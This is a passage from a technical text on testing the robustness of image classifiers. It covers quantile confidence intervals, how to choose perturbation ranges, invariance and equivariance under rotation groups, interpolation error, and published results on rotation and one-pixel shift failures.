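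Their critical magnitudes are for worst-case ℓ∞ perturbations. For each of up to 1,000 handwritten digits, a complete verifier searched a grid of perturbation sizes up to 0.4. They give two ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval. One sorts the critical magnitudes and uses two of them as the endpoints. With 100 images, the interval for the 5% quantile runs from the second smallest value to the eleventh smallest. The other assumes that the logarithms of the critical magnitudes are normally distributed.

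On three networks, the sorting method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the bell-curve method needed about 100. With fewer than 20 images, the sorting method often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. One reason is that its interval falls far short of 95% confidence with so few images. At 20 images, the formula sets the interval's lower end at the smallest critical magnitude, which is above the true 5% quantile 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The smallest value is a valid one-sided 95% limit only with 59 or more images, the same minimum as in the test for the 95th percentile of the displacement.

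The margin leaves out misclassified inputs, so, like robust accuracy, it has to be read together with ordinary accuracy. When curves cross, choosing a different quantile can still reverse the ranking, as Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge.

The same summary works for random noise if the tester defines each image's critical magnitude as the σ at which 1% of its noisy copies flip, much as Ford and colleagues did with errors. The 5% quantile of these values is the noise level at which 95% of images still have a flip rate of 1% or less, though this is not a worst-case guarantee.

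### Who chooses the range

The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft leaves the choice of perturbations to the organization that assesses the system, which is often its developer. It recommends formally describing their type, variability and intensity at the start of the project, with a justification. The noise should generally be something that can occur in the system's environment, such as power-line noise in a heart recording. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as the noise and blur that a camera produces in the dark.

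A sweep can be meaningless if its range has no such justification. In the cancer death data, the only input is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020. One standard deviation is about nine years, and the network's error doubles when the noise shifts the year by about six months. No user of the network will be that unsure of the year, so neither end of the curve corresponds to a failure that could happen in practice.

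Jacobs and colleagues related their noise range to the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel, which astronomers measure. Their noise lowered the typical ratio from 20 to about 0.5, so a user can look up a real image's ratio on the curve. For a car's camera, engineers could record sensor noise over a year of driving, sweep well beyond the highest level they find, and weight the flip rates by how often each level occurred.

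A sweep that only makes images worse than the training data can miss failures. Jacobs and colleagues also varied the blur from the atmosphere and telescope, both above and below its level in the training data. Both networks did worse on sharper images as well as blurrier ones. They had trained the networks on images with a blur of about 1 arcsecond, then used them to search a survey with a blur of about 0.8 arcseconds, and concluded that the search may well have missed several lenses.

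## Invariance under rotation and other group actions

Rotations differ from added noise because two rotations in a row make another rotation, and every rotation can be undone by another rotation. The simplest case is the set of quarter-turns of a square image. Let r be a clockwise turn by 90 degrees and e the transformation that changes nothing. Then e, r, r² and r³ are the turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

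### Groups, orbits and two requirements

A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity, which changes nothing, if applying any two members in turn gives another member, and if every member has an inverse in the set. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. For example, a 90° turn followed by a 180° turn gives a 270° turn, and a 270° turn undoes a 90° turn in the same direction. A group action is a group whose members transform inputs. Rotating a photograph by these angles is one example, and reordering the answer options of a multiple-choice question is another.

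The orbit of an image x is the set of all images that the group can produce from it, here x, rx, r²x and r³x. Most photographs have four different images in their orbit. A perfectly symmetrical letter S has only two, because it looks the same after a half-turn.

Two requirements are common, each for every g in the group and every input x:

- Invariance: f(gx) = f(x)
- Equivariance: f(gx) = g · f(x), where g on the right-hand side acts on the output

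A network is invariant under a group if it is stable at every input when the perturbation set is the whole group. If it is stable at x under the group, its output is the same over the whole orbit of x, so it is also stable at rx, r²x and r³x. Stability to noise at x does not guarantee stability at nearby images, because the noise ball around an image near the edge of x's ball contains images outside x's ball.

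Whether a network should be invariant or equivariant to rotation depends on its task. A tumour classifier reports whether a tissue slide contains a tumour. Turning the slide does not change the answer, so the classifier should be invariant. An outlining network returns a mask, an image with 1 at every tumour pixel and 0 elsewhere. If the tumour is in the top left corner, a clockwise quarter-turn moves it to the top right, and the mask has to move with it, so this network should be equivariant. An invariant outlining network would still mark the top left, which is now healthy tissue. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network that can do either task. Its inner layers are equivariant, and the type of pooling in the last layer makes the output invariant for classification or equivariant for outlining.

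The group can act differently on the output than on the input. If a network reports the area of a tumour and the compass direction of its longest axis, a quarter-turn of the image leaves the area unchanged and adds 90 degrees to the direction. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) uses "same-equivariance" when the same transformation acts on input and output, and "equivariance" for the general case. It also notes that if f is invertible, a matching output transformation always exists, because one can undo f, turn the input and apply f again. A tester therefore has to specify the output transformation in advance, since the claim that some transformation exists rules out very little.

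The tester also has to choose a group that suits the data. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook on symmetry in neural networks, compares tissue slides with road signs. The group for slides can include reflections, because a technician can put a slide under the microscope either way up. Mirroring a road sign can turn "left" into "right", so reflections do not belong in the group for signs.

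### Far apart in pixels but the same in meaning

A rotation can move an image a long way in pixel distance without changing what it shows. Suppose a black image of 28 by 28 pixels has a white vertical bar in the centre, 4 pixels wide and 20 long. A quarter-turn makes the bar horizontal and changes 128 pixels, so the ℓ2 distance is √128, or about 11.3. Erasing the bar changes only 80 pixels, a distance of about 8.9. Any ℓ2 ball around the original that includes the turned bar therefore also includes the blank image, so a tester could not replace a rotation requirement with a noise requirement at any radius.

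### Small rotations add up

Rotations of at most 5 degrees do not form a group, because two turns of 5 degrees make a turn of 10. This limits how far a tester can extend the example in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard, in which one image of a car must keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees.

Suppose the tester imposes the same requirement at every image of a domain that is closed under rotation, meaning that it contains every turned version of each of its images. Let R be a turn by 5 degrees. Stability at x gives f(Rx) = f(x). Since Rx is also in the domain, stability at Rx gives f(R²x) = f(Rx), and so on:

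f(x) = f(Rx) = f(R²x) = … = f(R³⁶x)

Stability under small rotations at every image is the same requirement as invariance under all rotations, because small rotations add up to any angle. For example, 36 rotations of 5 degrees turn a printed 6 into a 9. If a digit classifier's label never changes when any image is rotated by 5 degrees, it must give the 6 and the 9 the same label and get at least one of them wrong. Choosing a smaller angle only increases the number of steps, to 1,800 for a tenth of a degree.

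We used the same kind of chain earlier to show that a distance estimator with exact stability under noise has to be constant, because small amounts of noise can connect any two images. Rotations connect only images in the same orbit, so a tumour classifier can be invariant under all rotations and still separate tumours from healthy tissue.

For digits, the tester can limit the requirement to chosen inputs. If it applies to 1,000 upright digits, it covers rotations within 5 degrees of each one, and the chain stops after one step because the network need not be stable around the rotated images. The tester can also limit the domain. If valid digits tilt by at most 20 degrees either way, and the requirement covers only valid images, a valid 6 must turn at least 140 degrees to become a valid 9, and the network can switch labels anywhere in that gap. But the chain returns if the tester adds copies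 of each digit rotated at every 10 degrees and requires stability within 5 degrees of each copy.

A tolerance on the confidence also avoids the contradiction. Suppose the network's confidence that an image is a 6 should be at least 95% for an upright 6 and at most 5% for a 9. It must fall by at least 90 percentage points over the 36 turns of 5 degrees that take a 6 to a 9, so the tolerance for each turn must be at least 2.5 points.

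### What a pixel grid does to a rotation

Quarter-turns of a square image are exact. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) describes them as permutations of the pixels that need no interpolation, so no pixel value changes. Mirror reflections are exact for the same reason. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) uses groups that suit the grid, which combine whole-pixel shifts with quarter-turns, with or without reflections.

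At other angles, the new pixel centres fall between the old ones, and the program has to estimate the values there. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A single row of pixels shows the effect. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of itself and its left neighbour:

| Operation | Result |
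|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a pixel right | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Half a pixel right, twice | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| One whole pixel right | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Half a pixel right, then half a pixel left | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

Shifting an image by two half-steps does not give the same result as shifting it by one whole step, and shifting it back does not restore the original. *TSS* (2020), which develops robustness proofs for image transformations, likewise shows that rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. The transformations a tester applies therefore only approximately form a group.

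The corners are another source of error. Turning a square image moves its corners out of the frame and leaves gaps that the program fills, often with black. The gaps cover about 4% of the frame after a turn of 5 degrees and 17% after 45 degrees. If the network's label changes, the tester cannot tell whether the angle or the black triangles caused it. Putting the same round mask on every image, including the unturned ones, removes this difference between turned and unturned images.

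Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, define the interpolation error for angles β and γ as

ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x)

where T is a rotation followed by interpolation. The error affects what a certificate can cover. Suppose an attacker adds noise of size 0.3 to an image, and the network's label is stable within 0.5 of the noisy image. The original lies within that radius, so it must have the same label. Now suppose the attacker turns the image by 10 degrees instead, and the label is stable under further turns of up to 30 degrees. Turning the image back by 10 degrees produces a blurred copy, so the certificate does not cover the original.

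Their solution applies randomized smoothing to the angle, rotating the image by random angles with standard deviation σ instead of adding noise. If rotations composed exactly, the formula for noise would also apply to rotation, and a label with a share q of the votes would not change under rotations of up to σ · Φ⁻¹(q), which is about 23 degrees for σ = 10 degrees and q = 0.99. Because interpolation introduces an error, the rotation guarantee also depends on a guarantee against noise, so Fischer and colleagues first smooth the network against pixel noise, with a certified radius at least as large as a bound on the error.

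*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) reports that darkening the edges of images and filtering out fine detail can reduce the error. It also reports that errors from rescaling small photographs were too large to handle this way with satisfactory accuracy. Shrinking is harder than enlarging because enlarging is in principle reversible.

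Interpolation also leaves a small gap in the argument about the 6 and the 9. On a pixel grid, rotating a 6 by 5 degrees 36 times produces a blurred 9 in an image that has lost its corners. A network could in theory label this image "6" and a clean 9 "9" and still meet the requirement, but only by using the blur to tell them apart.

### Averaging over a group

A developer can make any network exactly invariant under a finite group by averaging its outputs over the orbit. For quarter-turns, the averaged network is

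F(x) = (f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)) / 4

Suppose a classifier gives a slide a tumour probability of 0.9 when upright and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 after turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, its label depends on how the technician placed the slide. Averaging the four probabilities removes this dependence. The average is 0.65, and if the slide arrives turned by 90 degrees, the four values become 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, which have the same average. In general, replacing the input x with hx changes each term f(gx) in the average to f(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh also takes every value in the group exactly once, so the sum contains the same terms in another order.

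For an outlining network, the program has to turn each mask back before averaging:

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹ · f(gx)

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. The result is exactly equivariant. *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows such an average for a tumour mask over eight versions of a tissue image, four turns and their mirror images, all viewed in the original orientation.

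The method works only if the transformations form a group. Suppose the outputs for an image rotated by −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging over −5, 0 and 5 degrees gives 0.8 for the original image. For the image rotated by 5 degrees, the average is over 0, 5 and 10 degrees, which gives 0.6. Averaging over all 72 multiples of 5 degrees would fix this in theory, but interpolation would still make the invariance approximate, and angles such as 2.5 degrees would not be covered.

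The main drawback of averaging is computing time, since averaging over four or eight transformations takes four or eight runs of the network. Averaging can also make a correct answer wrong. If the classifier gives a tumour a score of 0.9 when upright but 0.3 in each of the other three positions, the average is 0.45, and the system misses a tumour that the original network would have found. Averaging also removes any information carried by orientation. A digit reader averaged over quarter-turns gives the same scores to a printed 6 and its upside-down copy, a 9.

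Developers can also build the symmetry into the layers. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts its output. Pooling over all positions at the end makes the result invariant to shifts. More generally, *Towards the One Learning Algorithm Hypothesis* (2021) points out that averaging an equivariant representation over the group is enough to make it invariant. For quarter-turns, *Benefit of Structured Representations* describes a network that applies each filter in all four orientations. This design avoids four separate runs, but it has the same total number of channels as the ordinary network it is modelled on, so each orientation gets only a quarter of them.

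### Shifts and small deformations

Most of the variation in real images does not come from a small group of transformations. Two people write a 7 with different slants and curves, and no single shift or rotation turns one 7 into the other. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives another example, a video in which several objects move in different directions. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) concludes that "mere group invariance is in general too weak".

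Requiring invariance under deformations as well would go too far. As Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out, someone can deform a 1 into a 7. Limiting the requirement to small deformations does not help if it applies at every image, because small deformations add up just as small rotations do. They therefore require invariance only for shifts, and a bound for everything else. Let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which a deformation moves the point u, and let L_τx be the deformed image. For a representation Φ, which is the list of numbers that a classifier receives, the bound is

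‖Φ(L_τx) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · max |∇τ|

The gradient ∇τ measures how much the movement differs between neighbouring points. A shift moves every point equally, so its gradient is zero and the bound requires exact invariance, even to a shift of 50 pixels. Stretching the image by 1% gives a gradient of 0.01, so the output may change by at most 0.01 · C · ‖x‖.

A representation that is invariant to shifts can still be unstable under small stretches. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, gives the Fourier modulus as an example. It records how strongly each frequency is present in an image but not where, so shifting the image does not change it. Suppose a picture with 400 fine stripes is stretched by 1%, so that 396 remain in the frame. The peak moves from 400 to 396 and may no longer overlap with the old one, in which case the representation changes as much as it would between two unrelated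 stripe patterns. However small the stretch, a fine enough pattern has this effect. The Fourier modulus would get a perfect score on a test that only shifts images, so the test would not detect this instability.

Mallat's solution, the scattering transform, replaces the endless waves of the Fourier transform with wavelets, which are waves confined to a small area. At high frequencies each wavelet responds to a wide band, so 396 and 400 stripes produce similar responses. The transform takes the absolute values of the responses and averages them over a window. Averaging gives invariance to shifts but loses detail, so the next layer applies wavelets again to recover some of it. The result resembles a convolutional network with fixed filters instead of learned ones.

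Mallat proves the bound for this transform under some technical conditions, with an extra term for how quickly the gradient changes. The transform is exactly invariant to shifts only in the limit of an infinitely large window. For a finite window, the permitted change in the output grows with the shift and shrinks as the window gets wider. Bruna and Mallat think limited invariance is often better for classification, since the position of a feature can matter over longer distances.

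A separate bound for additive noise limits the change in the scattering output to at most the change in the input (a Lipschitz constant of 1). *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) likewise proves continuity under noise and invariance under group actions as separate theorems. Mallat also shows that stretching an image by a small amount s changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to s, with both upper and lower bounds. The lower bound rules out a constant representation, which would satisfy the upper bound.

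This kind of bound avoids the contradiction over the 6 and the 9. A turn of 5 degrees has a gradient of about 0.087, so it may move the output by up to 0.087 · C · ‖x‖. Over 36 turns, the changes can add up enough to separate the two digits. If the margin is large enough, the bound still guarantees that small deformations don't change the label, as a Lipschitz constant does for noise.

Bruna and Mallat call this bound "stability to deformations", but in ISO/IEC's terms it is a requirement on sensitivity. *Geometric Deep Learning* uses "deformation stability" or "approximate invariance" for a general version, in which the allowed change in output depends on how far a deformation is from the nearest member of the group. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) describes some networks as more "invariant" to small deformations than others. An engineer who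 applies the definition in the draft of Part 3 to "stable to deformations" would expect an output that never changes, which is the property Bruna and Mallat reject.

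## Testing group invariance, and what tests have found

To test invariance under quarter-turns, a tester can run the network on all four orientations of a photograph. If the four labels agree, the network is invariant at that photograph, because there are no other quarter-turns to check. This assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same input.

### Whole orbits, grids and random angles

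The only remaining uncertainty is about photographs the tester did not sample. If 299 randomly sampled photographs show no disagreement, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of photographs have a disagreement anywhere in their orbit. This takes 1,196 runs of the network, whereas the similar but weaker claim about random noise took about 89,000 runs.

Checking every element becomes impractical as the group grows. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and there are infinitely many rotation angles. The tester can instead draw group elements at random, which gives a bound on the probability of a violation, as it does for noise, or test a grid of evenly spaced elements.

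Suppose the label is wrong only for rotations within one 5-degree window. A grid of 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, always has an angle in that window, whereas 72 random angles all miss it 37% of the time. But a grid can also miss the same failures every time. For example, a grid of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees misses every failure caused by interpolation, because quarter-turns need none. Starting the grid at a random angle avoids this, though a window narrower than the spacing can still fall between two grid angles.

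For scores and other continuous outputs, the tester can also measure how fast the output changes as a rotation begins. Gruver and colleagues used this quantity, the Lie derivative, in 2023. If T_t is a rotation by the angle t, it is the limit of

(f(T_t(x)) − f(x)) / t

as t approaches 0. For an outlining network, the program turns the mask back by t before subtracting. If the derivative is zero at every image in an orbit, the output is constant over the whole orbit, since small rotations add up to any angle. A zero at one image only shows that the output is flat there. The derivative is also useless for labels, which stay constant between jumps, and a hidden staircase in the network can make it zero for the same reason that Goodfellow's staircase misled CLEVER.

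### The average and the worst case over one orbit

Suppose a classifier gives one tissue slide these tumour probabilities after eight turns:

| Turn | Tumour probability | Displacement from the upright slide |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 135° | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 180° | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 225° | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 270° | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 315° | 0.86 | 0.06 |

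The average displacement is 0.096 and the largest is 0.57, so with a tolerance of 0.10 the network passes if judged by the average and fails if judged by the largest. If technicians place slides at one of these eight angles at random, the hospital misses this tumour one time in eight. If one scanner always holds its slides at 135 degrees, the hospital misses the tumour every time it uses that scanner.

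The same gap appears in accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 slides and a network gets every slide wrong at exactly one of the eight turns, so its prediction is stable on none of them. Its average accuracy is 87.5%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of slides it gets right at all eight turns, is zero. A second network is stable on 875 slides, which it gets right at every turn, and gets the other 125 wrong at every turn. Its average and worst-case accuracy are both 87.5%.

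Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, score each image separately. They rotate it by random angles of up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to 3 pixels, and record the share of versions, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. If the network gets the original and four of five altered copies right, the score is 5/6, or 83%. They call an image weak if its score is below a chosen threshold, such as 75%. In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph of a bird correctly but called three rotated copies an airplane, a cat and a dog. It labelled another bird correctly at all of the same angles.

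Zhong and colleagues also built a program that flags weak images in use, when the true label is unknown. It makes several rotated and shifted copies of an image, squares the share of copies that get each label, and adds the squares. If two of five copies get label A and three get label B, the sum is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A 2–2–1 split over three labels gives 0.36. The program flags the image if the sum is low, which means that the labels are scattered. In their tests, it had an F1 score (which combines missed images and false alarms) of up to 99.1%. But because it tests stability, it cannot find an image whose copies all get the same wrong label, since the sum is then 1, the highest possible value.

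Averaging accuracy over angles also hides which angles cause failures. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that works well on rotations up to 10 degrees and badly beyond that. Its average accuracy is poor, but it may be usable on a camera that never tilts by more than 5 degrees. A curve of accuracy against angle, like the curve from a noise sweep, would show where accuracy drops.

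### Separating the angle from the interpolation

If a network's label changes when an image is turned by 30 degrees, the tester can check whether blur or missing corners caused the change by turning the original image by 30 degrees and then back. This leaves the image upright but damaged. If its label also differs from the original's, the damage alone could explain the change.

This control is slightly unfair, because the image turned there and back is interpolated twice and the turned image only once. A better comparison interpolates both images twice. The tester turns one copy of a photograph by 15 degrees twice in the same direction, turns another copy by 15 degrees and then back, and hides the corners of both with a round mask. Suppose the first treatment changes the network's labels for 120 photographs out of 1,000 and the second changes 45. Interpolation alone then accounts for 45 changes,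 and the other 75 are a fair estimate of what the angle adds.

The tester can avoid the problem for some angles. If an image has been turned by 5 degrees, turning it another 90 degrees moves its pixels without changing their values. If the network labels the 5-degree and 95-degree images differently, the cause must be their orientation.

### Randomization tests of symmetry

Statisticians use random group elements to answer a different question, which is whether a collection of data is itself symmetric. Suppose P is the distribution that the data come from. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, test the null hypothesis that transforming the data by any g in the group leaves P unchanged. The procedure is:

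1. Transform every data point by its own random group element, and compute the distance T between the original data and the transformed copy.
2. Make a new version of the data set by transforming every point at random again, and compute the same distance for this version.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B such distances.
4. Calculate the p-value, (1 + the number of these distances that are at least T) / (1 + B).

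If the null hypothesis is true, every point was equally likely to appear anywhere in its orbit, so the original data set is effectively one more random version. Its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 distances. If only 2 of 99 random versions have a distance of T or more, the p-value is 3/100. The calculation is exact for any number of data points and any B, provided the program breaks ties at random.

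Many distances would work. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is computed from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. For two samples, its square is the average similarity within the first, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. They applied their tests to satellite measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and to simulated particle collisions, where a broken symmetry could point to new physics.

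Testing whether a data set's distribution is symmetric does not show whether a network is invariant. Holiday photographs nearly always have the sky at the top, so a test on the data would easily reject invariance under quarter-turns, but a network could still give each photograph the same label in all four positions. Tissue slides have no natural "up", so their distribution may be perfectly symmetric, yet a network can change its label whenever a slide is rotated. The test on the data is useful mainly before the network is built, to check whether the group suits the data.

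#### The worst transformation

A distribution can change clearly under one transformation and barely change under most others. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, therefore look for the largest distance between the data distribution and any transformed version of it. They prove that finding the transformation that gives the largest distance is NP-complete in general, but that this distance is at most four times the average distance over the group.

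A short argument gives an even better factor. Let D(g) be the distance between the distribution and its version transformed by g, and suppose that transforming two distributions in the same way does not change the distance between them. Then for every g and h

D(g) ≤ D(h) + D(h⁻¹g)

because one can go from the original to the g version by way of the h version. Averaged over all h, each term on the right becomes the average distance, so no D(g) can exceed twice the average. For mirror reflection, the group has only two elements and D is zero for one of them, so the worst case is exactly twice the average.

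No such bound holds for a network's output at one input. For the tissue slide above, the largest displacement is 5.9 times the average. The argument fails because a turn from 90 to 135 degrees can move the output by a different amount than a turn from 0 to 45 degrees. A tester who knows only the average displacement for a slide therefore can't use this result to bound the largest displacement.

Soleymani and colleagues also show that a test on data does not need to try every transformation. If a quarter-turn leaves the distribution unchanged, so do two and three quarter-turns. Every finite group G has a set of at most log₂|G| elements that generate all the others, and testing those is enough. However, small differences can add up over several steps, so testing only these elements takes more data. Suppose the similarity score lies between 0 and 1, which limits the squared distance to 2, and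 the tester wants to detect a worst-case squared distance of 0.2 with 95% probability. For quarter-turns, their formula gives about 47,000 images if the program tests both the quarter-turn and the half-turn, and about 614,000 if it tests only the quarter-turn. These are safe upper limits, and fewer images may be enough in practice.

#### Applying the tests to a network

These tests can be used to compare the distribution of a network's outputs on inputs before and after random rotation. That distribution can stay the same even if the network is not invariant, because label changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the accuracy drop. If the network's outputs are repeatable, comparing f(x) directly with f(gx) is simpler and much stronger, since a single difference disproves invariance.

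A randomization test is more useful when the output is partly random or when each input allows only one run. Invariance then requires that rotating an input leave the distribution of its outputs unchanged. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) develops tests for this conditional symmetry, which is much closer to the invariance of a network. The general case is hard because the distribution of inputs may not be symmetric, but a tester can make it symmetric by rotating each input at random.

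Suppose a tester rotates each of 400 slides by a random number of quarter-turns, runs the network once on each, and finds that the average tumour probability is 0.13 higher for the highest-scoring orientation than for the lowest. If the network is invariant, the rotation had no effect on the output, so the tester can draw new random orientations for the recorded outputs and recalculate the difference without rerunning the network. If 11 of 999 redraws give a difference of at least 0.13, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, which is good evidence against invariance.

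A large p-value is not evidence for invariance, because symmetry is the null hypothesis. Changing the null from "exactly symmetric" to "nearly symmetric" does not solve this because, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) points out, a test that assumes closeness is also unsuitable for concluding that no deviation exists. The tester again has to start by assuming that the network fails.

If a test does not reject invariance, that is still evidence against an asymmetry of a given size when the sample is large enough that the test would almost certainly have detected it. This is why the sample sizes of Soleymani and colleagues matter. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* gives guarantees of this kind for several other distances and claims to be the first to do so for general groups against the worst-case transformation.

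### Worst-case rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how much the worst combination of a small rotation and shift can reduce a network's accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image in each direction. They tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for a total of 775 versions of every image, including the unchanged one. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

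| Images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy on the worst of 775 versions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 76% | 31% |

The grid has gaps of 2 degrees and, for ImageNet, 12 pixels, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower still. The CIFAR-10 network could score 3% on this test and still classify most rotated images correctly. If it misclassified a random 0.5% of versions, it would get all 775 versions of an image right only 2% of the time. Real errors cluster at certain angles, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher under one random transformation than under the worst one, though even random transformations could lower it by up to 30%.

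Their figures reflect several causes. The program filled gaps at the edges with black, and it used bilinear interpolation for all the rotations and for the 1.5-pixel shifts on the small images. The there-and-back control would show how much of the loss comes from the angle alone.

They also compared the grid with a gradient attack, which starts from a random rotation and shift and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases the network's error. Such attacks are very effective for pixel noise, but they did much worse than the grid for rotations and shifts, because the error rises and falls many times as the angle changes and the attack gets stuck on a minor peak. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of stability under rotation. A grid is practical here because it varies only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, compared with 3,072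 for pixel noise on a small colour photograph.

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images largely solved the problem for handwritten digits, but helped only a little on photographs. With this training, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly in every version tested, was 34%. Engstrom and colleagues raised it to 56% with two changes. During training, they drew ten random transformations of each image and trained the network on the worst of the ten, which took about six times as long. To classify an image after training, the program labelled several randomly transformed copies and returned the most common label.

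Training against worst-case pixel noise did not make the networks robust to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", and report that combining both kinds of attack lowered accuracy further than either alone. Kamath and colleagues found in 2021 that gains in robustness to rotation come with losses in robustness to worst-case noise. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about whether one kind of robustness also provides the other, and the second is about what happens when developers try to increase one of them further. On either view, a certificate for pixel noise is no evidence of robustness to rotation, so a developer who improves one should measure the other again.

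### Shifts of a single pixel

In theory, a convolutional network that pools over all positions should ignore a shift of one pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on six trained networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs each, using four kinds of one-pixel change:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally, and resized both cut-outs to the network's input size.
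- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same with a background that continued the colours of the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

The table shows how often the label changed for the first two. The networks came from the software packages PyTorch and Keras, except DenseNet121, which came only from PyTorch.

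| Change | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cut-out, PyTorch | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Moved cut-out, Keras | 5% | 14% | – |
| Black background, PyTorch | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Black background, Keras | 11% | 29% | – |

Every image was shifted in the same way, by too little for people to see, and nobody searched for a damaging shift. These are therefore ordinary flip rates rather than worst-case ones, and they are very high. The black background also avoids the usual problem with interpolation, because moving the small photograph by a whole pixel changes none of its pixel values.

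Label changes could come from near ties between two classes, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the probability of the original top class moved. For the PyTorch networks, it moved by an average of about 4 percentage points with the cut-outs and 6 to 9 points with the black background. These shifts are too large for near ties to be the whole explanation.

A small photograph on a black background looks unlike anything in the training data. The cut-outs resemble the training images much more closely, so their rates of 5% to 14% are a better guide to ordinary use. Azulay and Weiss defend the black-background test by pointing out that a fully invariant network would handle any image, familiar or not. The two versions of ResNet50 differ by more than chance can explain (with 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points), so a test result for a named design doesn't carry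 over to another trained copy of it.

#### Why pooling does not help

The theory assumes that each layer keeps its response at every position. To save computing time, most networks keep only some positions, for example every second one. Suppose a unit detects a cat's ear and responds only where the ear is exactly centred. In a single row of six positions, keeping the first, third and fifth gives:

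| | Responses | Kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by one | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blurred original | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Blurred and shifted by one | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

Without blurring, a one-pixel shift makes the ear disappear, but blurring keeps the sum the same. This is an example of the sampling theorem, under which sampling preserves a signal only if the samples come at least twice as often as the signal's fastest variation. The steps multiply across layers. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, Azulay and Weiss put the combined step at 60 pixels, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts.

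They checked this explanation by training simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones. Blurring before each reduction would fully solve the problem in a purely linear network, but it was only a partial solution in practice because real networks also have nonlinear steps that bring the sharp variations back.

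Training on shifted images has a different limit. According to Azulay and Weiss, networks learn to be invariant only for images very similar to typical training images. Photographers usually centre their subject, so the training helps less with objects near the edge. An invariance test that used only centred objects would miss this failure.

### Measuring invariance apart from accuracy

Most of these results mix invariance with accuracy, because a drop in accuracy depends on how accurate the network was to begin with. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) introduced measures of invariance and equivariance that separate these properties from accuracy. They used them to compare the two usual ways of building invariance into a network, which are training on transformed images and designing equivariant layers. They also examined how far invariance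 learned in training extends to unfamiliar images, where Azulay and Weiss had found it to be weak.

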